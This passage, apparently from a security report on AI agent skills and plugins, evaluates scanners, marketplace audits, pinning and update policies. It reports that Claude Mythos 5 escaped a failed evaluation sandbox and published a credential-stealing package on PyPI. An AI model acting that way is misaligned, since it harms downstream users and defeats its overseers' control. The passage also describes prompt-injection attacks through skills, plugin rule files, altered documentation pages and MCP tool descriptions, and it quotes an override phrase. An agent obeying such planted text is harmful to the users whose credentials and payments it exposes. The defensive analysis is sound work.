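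Better tools answer part of this objection. Anthropic's skill-creator lets an author test a skill without writing code. It runs test cases, grades the results and compares two versions without showing the grader which is which. The expert also has the best test material, which is old claims with the correct decisions. She can supply 20 of them and leave an engineer to automate the checks.

A small test suite can improve a skill quickly. In *Practical Guide to Evaluating and Testing Agent Skills*, the developer philschmid reports that work on about 20 cases raised one skill's pass rate from 66.7% to 100%. Because those cases guided the changes, the 100% is not an estimate of how the skill will perform on new requests. Agent Skills recommends setting aside about 40% of triggering queries and using them only to check whether improvements carry over.

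Organisations differ in how much testing they require. Apache Magpie will not release a skill without an evaluation suite. Red Hat's *Evaluating skills*, written for contributors to its documentation tools, strongly encourages tests but doesn't require them. *Testing and Evals*, from the consultancy Aimpoint Digital, describes an automated check that only establishes whether the test files exist. A human reviewer judges whether they match the skill.

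A company could use a lighter review for skills that contain only instructions. A subject expert would approve the content, a colleague would read the whole text, and the author would run a short test suite with a tool such as skill-creator. A security engineer would review the skill only if it included code, approved tools in advance or sent the agent to an outside address. The team could try the skill with a few users and check the results before offering it to everyone.

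The main risk is that a skill without code can still do harm through the agent's existing tools, and most of the malicious skills that VirusTotal counted contained no malicious code. The head of travel could copy useful-looking text from a public skill without noticing a harmful line in it. She may also find it hard to tell which route applies. Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* describes the belief that skills are "just markdown files" as a common misconception, since a skill can also register hooks. Software should therefore check for code and special settings before a skill enters the lighter route, and again after every edit.

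The choice of route should also depend on what the agent can do. The lighter route is reasonable for the expenses skill if the agent can only draft replies for a clerk to check. If the agent can pay claims or send email outside the company, the same skill should get a full review. In either case, the company should have a second person read the skill, since one page takes only a few minutes to read.

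## Whether automated scanning can decide what to admit

A company can have an employee read each new skill, but a marketplace that receives thousands of new versions a day can't. Marketplaces therefore rely on scanners, and some companies now scan the extensions their staff upload. People who favour scanning think that marketplaces and companies can admit or reject extensions based on the scanner's verdict, and that people need to review only disputed cases.

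### The case for scanning

ClawHub had scan verdicts for 67,453 skills at the end of May 2026. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each would need more than 11,000 hours, or over six years of full-time work, to check them all once. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured the time or money six scanners needed per skill. Scanners that used only fixed rules took between 0.05 and 25 seconds, while those that used a language model cost between 0.04 and 55 US cents at commercial prices.

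Scanning works best on malware that somebody has already identified. For *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) gathered 703 malicious skills that attackers had published on ClawHub. Two accounts published 81% of them, and most followed one pattern, with instructions for the user or agent to install a supposedly necessary program first. VirusTotal recognised 99.3% of the 609 skills that delivered malware. An attacker who copies one template hundreds of times is easy to stop once a scanner can recognise it.

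Rules can also find careless code, often without anyone having to judge the author's intentions. In ClawHub's data, they flagged 1,219 skills for apparent passwords or keys and 166 for weakened checks on encrypted connections. A scan of the finance team's receipt script could find a forgotten password before a colleague opened the file.

### How scanners reach a verdict

The simplest method is pattern matching, which compares a skill's text and files with stored rules. A rule might describe a known malicious file, a command that downloads and runs a program, or the phrase "ignore previous instructions". Matching is fast and gives the same answer every time, but it finds only what someone has written a rule for. In one of the collections that Yang and colleagues used, the attacks were instructions in ordinary language, and two leading scanners run without a language model caught 7.5% and 11.8%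 of them.

*Data-flow analysis* follows a piece of data through a program. If a script reads a receipt and later sends its contents to an outside address, the analysis connects the two steps. It works only for programming languages that the scanner supports, and it can't determine whether the user wanted the data to go there. Scanners often get this wrong. One blocked a phone-call skill because the skill logs in by sending a key to the service that issued it.

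A language model can greatly improve detection because it can compare what a skill does with what it is supposed to do. A scanner from the networking company Cisco caught 36.1% of malicious skills with its rules and data-flow analysis, and 95.1% when Yang and colleagues added the open model Qwen3.6. But a model can also dismiss a correct finding. Yang and colleagues examined 177 misses by skill-vetter, a skill that guides a coding agent through a review. In 151 of them, the agent had noticed the harmful content and then dismissed it, most often because the reviewed skill contained no code to carry it out.

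Model verdicts also vary between runs. Yang and colleagues ran each scanner three times on the same skills. On one set from public marketplaces, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict on 64.3% of the skills. Its average accuracy varied much less, so a published score would not show a skill's author that the same skill could pass one day and fail the next.

The most direct method is to run the skill in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with decoy passwords and keys, as Liu and colleagues did in their follow-up survey. A decoy that leaves the sandbox is much stronger evidence than a suspicious line of code. Guo, Jia and colleagues gave an agent a task that matched each skill's description, then logged the files it opened, the programs it started and the connections it made for up to six minutes. *SkillSentry* (2026) describes a further check that repeats the task with the skill disabled.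 If an effect disappears, the skill caused it, and the scanner then considers whether the advertised task required it.

A sandbox reveals only what a skill does during the test. It is also less useful against a skill that makes the agent give false answers, because false answers leave no trace in the files or network records. Guo, Jia and colleagues had to use a second language model to judge those cases, which brings back the uncertainty that the sandbox was meant to remove.

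The results below come from Yang and colleagues' tests on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills.

| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | Patterns | 7.4% | 0% |
| Cisco skill-scanner | Patterns and data flow | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| Cisco skill-scanner | The same, with Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector | Patterns | 52.0% | 17.3% |
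| NVIDIA SkillSpector | Patterns, with GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | Agent using GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% |
| skill-vetter | Agent using Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% |
| skill-vetter | Agent using GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 30.8% |

The two skill-vetter rows differ only in the model, yet the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless skills that the scanner blocks) is five times as high with GPT-5.4. A company that changes the model behind its scanner therefore needs to retest the scanner. About 73% of the malicious skills had been written by researchers for earlier benchmarks, and scanners generally did worse on skills from real marketplaces.

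### ClawHub's audits

Under the first rules it announced after the attacks of February 2026, OpenClaw automatically approved skills that VirusTotal rated benign, added a warning to those rated suspicious, and blocked downloads of those rated malicious. The Hacker News (2026) reported that ClawHub would also rescan every active skill daily, in case its content had changed.

The process now has more layers. An AI reviewer called ClawScan considers the results of several scanners along with a skill's origin and moderation history. SkillSpector and AI-Infra-Guard contribute findings, but neither can block a skill by itself. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes the main question as coherence, or whether a skill's name, description, requested access and contents fit together.

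ClawHub shows users two ratings. The risk level measures how much power a skill has, and the audit status, such as "pass", "review", "warn" or "malicious", indicates how the user should respond. Many of the surveys of public skills grouped powerful skills with malicious ones, so showing the ratings separately is an improvement.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that ClawScan judged 61.9% of the 67,453 skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% (206) malicious. "Suspicious" means that someone should review the skill before trusting it, so the audit left more than 25,000 skills for users to judge.

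The individual scanners rarely agreed. At least one of VirusTotal, SkillSpector and ClawHub's own rules flagged 35,600 skills, but all three flagged only 468. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawScan classified as malicious, while SkillSpector had flagged 14. None of the scanners had flagged another 50 of the 206, and for these ClawScan relied on other information, such as where the skill came from.

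Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, argue that the scanners disagree because they look for different things. VirusTotal checks files for malware, while SkillSpector looks for instructions and permissions that could be dangerous. That explanation fits the pattern, but readers can't tell from the data which scanner was right, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced nearly all the final verdicts and the published data includes no human labels to compare them with.

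Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills on ClawHub between February and May 2026 that the marketplace had not blocked. At least one had an overall pass. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. These cases show that the audits could fail, but not how often.

### Anthropic's pass, warn and fail

According to Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*, Claude reviews third-party skills and plugins inside customers' organisations whenever someone uploads or edits them, usually within two minutes. This scanning is on by default for organisations on the Enterprise plan that had not chosen a setting before 2 October 2026.

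A *pass* means that the scan found no sign of malice, and the extension installs normally. A *warn* means that Claude couldn't fully verify the extension, and users can continue after acknowledging a caution. A *fail* means that the scan detected malicious content, and the extension stays blocked unless an owner or someone with the right permission allows it. That exception covers only one version. Anthropic stores each result, so re-uploading an unchanged skill returns the same verdict. This prevents authors from resubmitting until they get a pass, but it also preserves any mistake the scan made.

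The scan leaves out several things that a company might expect it to cover:

- extensions that were in the organisation before scanning was switched on
- skills that users create with Claude
- MCP servers, and skills shared through them
- organisations that manage their own encryption keys, have a zero-retention agreement or use a set-up for American health data

In the expenses example, the scan would cover a receipt reader from a marketplace but not a claim-checking skill that the head of travel wrote with Claude. It would also leave out the server that pays the claims, which is the most powerful part of the system.

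Anthropic warns that passing the scan doesn't guarantee a skill is safe, and that the scan won't catch a skill that behaves wrongly but isn't malicious. For example, a receipt script that misreads German amounts would pass. The guide gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so a customer can't tell how much to rely on a pass.

### Why most alerts are false when malware is rare

Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 skills and 16 are malicious, which is close to the rate in the survey that confirmed 157 malicious skills. Suppose also that a scanner catches 90% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

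| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| Harmless | 499 | 9,485 | 9,984 |
| Total | 513 | 9,487 | 10,000 |

Fewer than 3% of the alerts are correct, so blocking every flagged skill would turn away about 35 harmless skills for each malicious one. The problem may be slightly worse, because Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157 cases and accepted only 95 as clearly malicious. At that rate, the marketplace would have about 10 malicious skills rather than 16.

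A pass is still informative. About one skill in 625 was malicious before the scan, compared with about one in 6,000 among those that passed. In an outbreak where 8% of skills were malicious, the share one security company found on ClawHub in February, the same scanner would produce 720 correct alerts and 460 false ones.

At the lower rate, half the alerts would be correct only if the scanner wrongly flagged no more than about one harmless skill in 700. None of the scanners that caught most malicious skills in Yang and colleagues' tests came close to that. VirusTotal raised only 4 false alarms among 4,000 harmless skills in *MalSkillBench*, but this probably understates its false alarm rate, because those skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which used VirusTotal. It also caught only 21.6% of the malicious skills in the full benchmark, most of which researchers had created to cover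 a wider range of attacks.

False alarms are a smaller problem for a company than for a marketplace. If staff request 20 new skills a month, a 5% false-alarm rate means about one unnecessary investigation a month. At that volume, someone at the company can read every flagged skill, and should probably read the others too.

### What happened when researchers looked at the whole project

In March 2026, the marketplaces' own scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) suspected that many of these flags were wrong because the scanners had examined each skill on its own. Many skills belong to larger software projects, whose code and documentation can explain behaviour that otherwise looks alarming. For example, a skill that reads a database password is less surprising in a project that manages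 databases.

The team took skills from GitHub projects and kept only those that both Cisco's scanner and the team's own GPT-5.3 analysis had flagged. It drew a random sample of 3,000 and could copy the project files for 2,887. A language model then compared each of these skills with its project's introduction and a selection of the project's code. Only 15 of the 2,887 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

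The 0.52% figure can't replace the 46.8% figure for ClawHub, because Holzbauer and colleagues left ClawHub's skills out of the second check, as they had no GitHub projects to compare the skills with. The check also cleared any skill whose project didn't look malicious, so it would have missed a harmful skill in a respectable-looking project. Two people checked 18 of the projects and judged them all benign, but a sample that small can't rule out a problem in up to 15% of the projects.

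The study is good evidence that scanners overestimate the danger when they lack context, but weaker evidence that the cleared skills are safe. The extra check cost about one cent per skill, so a marketplace could afford to run it on everything its first scanner flags.

### One company's trial

In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (November 2026) report running SkillSpector, without its optional language model, on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files that their company, Workloft, used or could install. The scanner produced 276 high or critical findings. They read all of them and found nothing malicious. Seven findings were accurate, including four about older skills that told the agent to read a file of passwords directly. The other 269 were false alarms, some of which came from skills that quoted "ignore previous instructions" to warn the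 agent against obeying it.

Alfred and Bob then planted ten malicious skills of their own. A rule that blocked any skill with a high or critical finding stopped nine. SkillSpector's default rule, which adds the findings into a risk score, would have let four through. The stricter rule would also have blocked 41 of the 107 harmless items, so the company now has a person review whatever is blocked.

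The trial is small, and the same people ran the scanner, wrote the planted skills and judged the findings. The scanner caught nine of the ten planted skills, so the true miss rate could be as high as 39%. But few companies have published results from their own files, and the trial gives a realistic idea of the work involved. Someone had to read 276 alerts to find seven accurate ones, and those seven concerned careless or deliberately broad settings rather than an attack.

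### Trail of Bits' advice to curate

In *The sorry state of skill distribution*, published in June 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits reports that it bypassed every scanner it tested, mostly within an hour. It concludes that organisations should not leave decisions about trust to an automated tool, and should instead curate their own collection of extensions, know where each one comes from, fix it to a specific version and control who can add or update it. The firm strongly discourages using public marketplaces for agents that do sensitive work.

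The result is a serious objection to letting a scanner decide alone, because an attacker needs only one version that passes. Scanning is still useful because many real attackers reuse old malware that scanners already recognise. Trail of Bits isn't neutral, since the curated collections it recommends include its own, but its advice follows normal practice for other software. Whoever runs a curated collection must still decide whether to accept each extension, and a scan can help.

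### How scanner makers reply

Most scanner makers don't claim that a scan is enough. Cisco calls its scanner a best-effort tool in its documentation and says that a clean result doesn't guarantee safety, according to VPN Central's *Trail of Bits says AI skill scanners from ClawHub, Cisco, and skills.sh*. OpenClaw called VirusTotal's scans "not a silver bullet" when it introduced them. Koc and colleagues argue against using any single scanner to allow or block skills, and favour several kinds of scan, with human judgement for disputed cases. They consider sandbox testing the most accurate signal, but too demanding to use easily across a whole marketplace.

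Tencent reports much better results for its own scanner, AI-Infra-Guard. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) introduces SkillTrustBench, a set of 5,520 test cases, and reports that the scanner scored above 0.98 on it with the strongest models. The score combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect. Yang and colleagues ran the same scanner with Qwen3.6 on 300 skills from that benchmark and got an average of 0.865. They used a different model and may have counted borderline cases differently, so the scores don't contradict each other. Still, Tencent built both the scanner and the test, and a customer who doesn't use one of the strongest models should expect results closer to the independent score.

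Other independent tests found the same trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. In *MalSkillBench*, a scanner from the software company Sentry had the best detection rate, catching 98.4% of malicious skills, but it also flagged 937 of 4,000 harmless ones. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) reports that Cisco's scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills and flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. Adding a small language model made it catch fewer malicious skills and flag more harmless ones, although a larger model had greatly improved detection in Yang and colleagues' tests.

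Training a detector on known examples doesn't solve the problem either. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined skills from 13 public sources and tested detectors on sources left out of their training. The best one caught 95.6% of malicious skills but also flagged 62.4% of harmless ones, apparently because it had learned to treat unfamiliar skills as dangerous. A company's internal skills would be unfamiliar in the same way. An audit can also be so strict that its verdict is no longer useful. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported that over 90% of popular ClawHub skills failed its audit.

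Some of these errors can be fixed. Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to correct mistakes they had found, for example by telling it to distinguish attacks from careless code. With GPT-5.4, the average number of false alarms on 150 new harmless skills fell from 66 to 9, and the number of missed attacks on 150 malicious ones fell from 11 to 6. The new version still missed 32 of 154 malicious skills on a benchmark they had not used to find the mistakes. Better instructions can therefore save reviewers a lot of work, but reviewers could not have safely relied on a pass from the improved scanner.

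### A test that would settle scanning's value

These benchmarks contain far more malicious skills than a marketplace normally receives, and their attacks don't change when a scanner catches them. A better test would use real submissions and attackers who can adapt.

To test its scanner, a marketplace could hold 5,000 consecutive submissions while two reviewers read each one without seeing the scanner's verdict. This sample would be large enough to measure a 5% false-alarm rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. At the usual rate of malicious submissions, however, it would include only about eight malicious skills, too few to measure detection. The marketplace would therefore also need outside testers to write malicious skills, with several days to revise each one after a failed attempt. If they wrote 299, the scanner would have to catch all 299 to rule out a miss rate above 1%. The marketplace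 should scan each skill several times because the verdict can change between runs.

A second group of reviewers could read the same skills along with the scanner's report. If they found more faults or worked faster than the first group, scanning would be worth using even if its results weren't enough on their own to decide what to admit. If the report made no difference, or led reviewers to trust skills just because they had passed, a company that already reads every extension would gain little from scanning.

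The scanner could take over admission decisions from the reviewers only if it let through no more of the planted skills than they did and blocked few good ones. If most of the planted skills eventually passed, marketplaces should still use scanners to remove known malware, but they should stop presenting a pass as a reason to install something.

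## Controlling sources and versions

A review or scan covers only the files that exist when it is done. The author can publish different files under the same name the next day, and an agent that updates its extensions automatically will install them without anyone repeating the check. Some security specialists therefore think the best safeguard is control over who may introduce or change an extension. Trail of Bits' advice to curate is based on this view. Red Hat makes a similar argument in a guide for plugin makers, saying that "plug-in security is really repository security". A repository is where a project keeps its files and their history, and anyone who can write to it can change what every user installs from it.

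It is also easier to check a file's source and version than to judge its contents. A computer can check whether a file came from an approved repository and whether it is identical to the one a colleague approved, and get the same answer every time, whereas two experts may disagree about whether a page of instructions is malicious.

### What each control guarantees

| Control | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
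|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of sources | The extension came from an approved source | What that source publishes, now or later |
| Internal catalogue | Someone at the company admitted the extension | How carefully they checked it |
| Pin by hash | The files are the ones the company reviewed | Anything outside those files |
| Signature | The holder of a key issued the file, and nobody has altered it since | Whether the file is safe |
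| Provenance record | Which repository and process produced the package | Whether the repository held malicious code |
| Dependency list | Which packages and services the extension uses | Whether they are safe |

Each entry in an allowlist should specify an exact repository or account. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. During a security evaluation whose isolation had failed, Claude Mythos 5 registered an account on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages, and published a package that stole credentials. Within about an hour, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. An allowlist that approved all of PyPI would have permitted this package. Approving skills by name is also unreliable. *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* (ramimac.me) points out that different authors can give their skills the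 same name, and that anyone can call a skill "verified" or "official".

A catalogue restricts what employees can install only if the client refuses everything that isn't in it. Otherwise, employees can bypass it, for example by copying a skill into a folder on their laptops. In November 2026, GitHub gave administrators a setting that requires Copilot's skills, hooks, MCP servers and other additions to come through plugins, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*. This stops employees from adding them in other ways, but administrators still have to decide which plugins to allow.

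Pinning depends on a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program computes from a file or folder. Adding a comma to the file changes the string, and with a modern hash nobody can feasibly make a different file that produces the same string. Git, the usual system for storing code, identifies each saved version (a *commit*) by a hash, usually 40 characters long. A version number gives much weaker assurance, because a publisher may be able to attach the same number to different files. Without a pin, an agent may run whatever version is newest. Anthropic warns that if a request through its programming interface doesn't specify a skill's version, an upload by anyone in the workspace "immediately changes what production agents run".

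A signature shows who published a file, not that it is safe. A vendor can sign a script that misreads German receipts, and a thief with the vendor's key can sign malware. The signer may not be a person. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent has signed every commit it makes since April 2026 (GitHub, *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*, 2026). Before then, it could not commit to repositories that accept only signed commits. A company that relied on that rule to ensure a person had made each change now needs another check.

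Provenance records show where a package came from. Red Hat recommends *Trusted Publishing*, which gives a release process a short-lived credential for one repository and workflow, so there is no permanent password to steal. It also points to SLSA, a framework for recording what built a package, and Sigstore, a system that signs packages and enters each signature in a public log. With such records, the company could confirm that its receipt script came from the finance team's repository and not from somebody's laptop. Red Hat sells a private version of the signing service, but acknowledges that the full set-up is more than a plugin with one maintainer needs.

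A dependency list, often called a software bill of materials, is most useful after someone discovers a flaw. If the flaw is in an image library, the company can look up which extensions contain that library. A *lockfile* also fixes the version of each package, so that installing the script twice gives the same result. An agent's list should include any web pages that a skill tells the agent to read, which an ordinary software inventory would probably leave out.

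### A reviewed file that led to an unreviewed page

Approval covers only what somebody reviewed, and the extension that later runs may be different. In June 2026, the security firm AIR demonstrated this without changing the skill it had built, which was for designing web pages. AIR got the skill into a popular collection and advertised it on Instagram.

The skill's files contained no malicious code. They sent the agent to online documentation for a Google design tool and told it to follow what it found there. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) examines the file and its review record on GitHub, and observes that an honest author would write much the same instructions for a new tool. But the link led to a site that AIR controlled, and AIR changed the page after the skill had passed its checks.

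Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that every scanner AIR tried had marked the skill safe. AIR, which sells security products, says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The payload was harmless by design and collected only users' email addresses. Hoppe could still find the skill's main file in the public collection three months later.

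Pinning would not have prevented this, and a signature would have stayed valid, because the reviewed file never changed. Reviewers who follow Anthropic's checklist confirm that links lead to the expected domains, which would have caught this skill if they knew the tool's real address. But even a genuine site can be hacked or sold. A stronger remedy is to copy the documentation into the skill's folder so that the hash covers it, though somebody then has to keep the copy up to date.

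An official source can distribute an extension with a similar weakness. Red Hat reports that researchers at Pluto Security tested Hookify, a plugin in Anthropic's official marketplace. The plugin read rule files from whatever project the user had opened and passed them to the model as trusted instructions. In tests with Claude Opus 4.6, all five texts the researchers planted made the model leak secrets from the computer. Anthropic closed the report because the user had already chosen to trust the project's folder. An allowlist would have admitted Hookify because its source was genuine, and pinning its version would have kept the weakness in place.

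### Clones that changed after people had installed them

The attackers behind the cloned skills on skills.sh, which Zenity reported in August 2026, changed the skill files themselves. TechRadar reports that they waited until the clones had gained a solid number of downloads, then added instructions to collect passwords, access keys and other credentials from the user's computer. Zenity reported 1.7 million downloads for one family, a figure that counts installs rather than individual users. Zenity also found hundreds of empty package names that it believes attackers had reserved for later use.

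Here the users wrongly treated a skill's past behaviour as evidence about its next version. Pinning an early version would have kept the harmless code. An allowlist naming the original author's repository would have worked better by excluding the clone from the start.

Attackers can also take over the repository of a genuine skill. According to AIR's own figures in *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September, takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills already in use affected 134,000 agents. A working pin would stop such an attack, but an allowlist wouldn't, because the repository's address stays the same.

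Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity reported. This stopped new installs, but users who already had the skills were still at risk until they deleted them. A company therefore needs to know which extensions each employee has installed and be able to remove them remotely. Some clients make this easier. According to GitHub's *CLI plugin reference*, Copilot's command-line tool won't remove a marketplace while any of its plugins are installed, unless the user chooses to uninstall them too.

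Deleting an extension may not undo what it has already done. Trent reports that one family of malware has added hooks to Claude Code's settings, outside the package that carried it. These hooks can remain after someone uninstalls the package, so clean-up has to include the agent's settings. Any stolen credentials also need replacing.

### Plugin4Shell and the pins that nobody checked

AIR's September report showed that a pin could fail even when a marketplace had recorded it correctly. The flaw, which AIR named Plugin4Shell, affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Each agent requested the pinned commit of a plugin but never verified that it had received that commit. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could supply different code, and the agent would still report a successful install of the reviewed version.

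The attack could work without the user doing anything, because Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default. An installed plugin could change from harmless to malicious at the next update. In *Plugin4Shell*, Constantin (2026) describes a one-line fix. After fetching the code, the agent checks which commit it has and stops if this doesn't match the pin.

AIR found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September:

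| Agent | Vendor's response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June. The release notes don't mention the fix. |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0. OpenAI's list of changes mentions the new check, and AIR verified it on 12 August. |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported, and no sign of one in the list of changes. |
| Gemini CLI | Google confirmed on 4 August that it would not fix the flaw, because it is retiring the product. |

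AIR has a commercial interest here too. It sells its own marketplace and filter, and says customers who used them were unaffected. It also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier account of hijacked skills. But Anthropic and OpenAI changed their software in response, which is good evidence that the flaw was real. AIR's claim of "millions of agents" refers to agents exposed to the flaw, not known victims.

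AIR explains that a marketplace could restrict plugins to hosting services that block the deceptive names used in most versions of the attack, but that this would exclude hosts the agents officially support and would not protect Gemini CLI. The check therefore has to happen where the code is installed. A company can add its own check by following Anthropic's advice to hash each reviewed skill and verify the hash at deployment. The verification must compute a new hash from the installed files, because only reading the pin in the catalogue would repeat the agents' mistake.

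It isn't clear how many users had pinned plugins. AIR describes pinning as the industry's answer to altered plugins. Red Hat wrote in August that Claude Code's marketplace offered no version pinning or content hash, and that users who reinstalled a plugin got whatever was on its main branch. Digital Matters describes a pin as an optional part of a marketplace's catalogue, so both accounts may be right about different plugins. Copilot's command-line tool gained pinning in a release described in *github/copilot-cli v1.0.70-0*. A dishonest owner could alter an unpinned plugin without Plugin4Shell by publishing an ordinary update.

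### MCP servers that change after approval

Pinning is harder when part of an extension runs on somebody else's computer. A plugin can fix the address of a remote MCP server, but the server's operator decides what the server returns. Red Hat notes that the operator can change this without a commit, a review or an automated test in the plugin's repository. If an outside firm ran the payment server in the expenses example, it could add a sentence to the tool's description about which bank account to use. The plugin's hash would stay the same, and the agent would read the new sentence the next time it loaded the tools.

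The company could compute a separate hash of the tool list, covering each tool's name, description and arguments. Its client, or a gateway in front of the server, would then block the tools whenever the hash changed. This would stop payments even when the operator had only corrected a spelling mistake. That interruption is reasonable for a tool that moves money, but probably not for one that looks up train times.

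The tool-list hash wouldn't catch a change to a server's code if the description stayed the same. If the company runs the server itself, it can pin the program as well. If an outside operator runs it, the company has to rely on the contract, repeated tests and limits on what the server can reach.

### Malicious code with valid papers

A provenance record can be accurate even when the package is malicious. If an attacker gets code into the genuine repository, the usual build process will package it, and the record will correctly name the repository and the build process. The weakness is in the control over who can change the repository, which the record doesn't cover.

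In September 2026, Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, reported an intrusion that shows how an attacker can reach that position. In Trent's account, the attacker hijacked a software company employee's session with an AI coding assistant, and the assistant recommended a malicious package. Once installed, the package stole access tokens for the company's code. The attacker then spread a worm to roughly 100 internal repositories and poisoned a package published under the company's name. Customers who allowed packages from that company would have let this one in. If the company's release process signed packages automatically, the poisoned package would have had a valid signature.

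Red Hat's main defence is to ensure that no single account can change what users receive. At least one other person must approve every change, and two must approve changes to sensitive files. These rules also apply to administrators, because attackers want their accounts most. The files that control building and publishing need the strictest protection, since anyone who can edit them may be able to publish a package without touching the plugin's own code. Only maintainers should be able to create a release tag (the label that marks a commit as a version), and nobody should be able to move one afterwards.

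These rules stop an attacker with one stolen account if the second person reads the change itself and not just its description. They are less effective against an attacker who can make harmful instructions look plausible. Red Hat's automated checks can flag dangerous code but not a harmful sentence in SKILL.md, so both reviewers have to notice it themselves. After an attack, investigators can still use provenance to identify which builds came from the compromised repository.

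### The cost of delaying updates

A pin blocks good changes as well as bad ones. If the image library in the receipt script has a flaw, the script keeps using the flawed version until somebody approves a new one. Attackers can learn about the flaw from the published fix, so the risk may rise on the day the fix comes out.

Ordinary website software shows how much harm a delay can do. In July 2026, attackers began exploiting a flaw in WordPress that let them take over a site without logging in. Securonix's *One missing array element* cites figures from the security firm watchTowr, whose decoy sites recorded tens of thousands of attempts and more than 100 cases in which an attacker created an administrator account. A site owner who waited a month for the next scheduled review would have taken a serious risk. But the flaw had arrived in an earlier update, version 6.9, so sites still on an older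 version didn't have it.

Another WordPress case from the same month supports waiting before installing new releases. Wordfence (2026), which sells WordPress security, reports that it detected a deliberately planted weakness in a new release of a video plugin within two hours. WordPress.org closed the plugin to downloads before the release reached users. The credential-stealing package that Claude Mythos 5 published was available for only about an hour. A company that waited even a day would have avoided both.

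Waiting works in such cases because somebody else finds the problem first. That can be someone who checks new releases, as Wordfence did, rather than a victim. The waiting period has to restart with every version, because the clones that Zenity found would otherwise have passed it while they were still harmless. Waiting doesn't protect against a page or server that changes without a new release.

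The objection is therefore a good argument against pinning a version and forgetting it, but a weaker one against pinning in general. Red Hat recommends combining fixed versions with Dependabot, a service that proposes updates. A person or a test still decides when to accept each update. Trent advises turning off automatic updates wherever an agent doesn't fully verify what it installs. A company that does this needs its own way of learning about fixes, because the agent will no longer install them automatically.

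### An update rule for the expenses skill

The internal register that Anthropic recommends lists each skill's owner, version and latest test results as well as its dependencies. For the expenses skill, the part about sources and versions might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

```
Extension:    check-expense-claim, version 1.4
Source:       Finance extensions repository, commit 7d1e...c08a
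Folder hash:  b52f...91e6
Packages:     Image library 4.2.0, fixed by lockfile
Services:     Payment server, tool-list hash 3ac9...7f40
Reads:        Travel policy, version 7
Client:       Claude Code 2.1.179 or later
Previous:     Version 1.3, kept in case 1.4 fails
```

The client's version belongs in the record because earlier versions of Claude Code may not honour the pin. The team also needs a rule for each kind of change:

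| Change | Earliest date for use | Checks before use |
|---|---|---|
| New wording or a new rule in the skill | When the checks are complete | A second person reads the changes, and the full evaluation suite passes |
| Routine update to the image library | Seven days after publication | Scan, comparison with the old version, and the full suite |
| Fix for a flaw that a receipt could exploit | The same day | Confirmation that the fix is genuine, a scan, and the script's unit tests |
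| Different tool list on the payment server | After review, with payments stopped until then | Contract tests, plus the hostile-receipt and failed-payment cases |
| New version of the client | Seven days after publication, or sooner for a known flaw | Full suite, and a test that the client rejects a folder with the wrong hash |

The choice of seven days is a judgement, and three might do as well, since the two malicious releases described above came to light within hours. The same-day route departs from Anthropic's advice to give every update a full security review and the full test suite. The company would accept less testing for a few days to close a known vulnerability, and would complete the remaining checks within the week.

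Suppose the library's maker publishes version 4.2.1 to fix a flaw that lets a specially made picture run code. Strangers supply the receipts, so an attacker could easily reach this flaw. The dependency list shows that the receipt script uses 4.2.0, so the team takes the same-day route. It checks the maker's announcement against a public security notice, because an attacker could also label a malicious release as urgent. It then runs the script on its sample receipts, including the German one, and publishes version 1.5 of the skill with a new hash.

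If a test fails, the team should switch off the script until it can solve the problem. Clerks would then have to type in the totals by hand, about 20 a day for 400 claims a month. The team can't go back to an earlier version this time because versions 1.3 and 1.4 both contain the flawed library. It withdraws both from the catalogue so that nobody restores them in a later emergency.

The team won't always know an update is urgent. Anthropic released its Plugin4Shell fix on 16 June without mentioning it in the release notes, and AIR didn't publish the flaw until 17 September. A company that rushed only announced fixes, and otherwise updated once or twice a year, could have used the faulty version all summer. Under the seven-day rule, it could have had the fix by 23 June without knowing about the flaw.

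## Limiting what an extension can do when it runs

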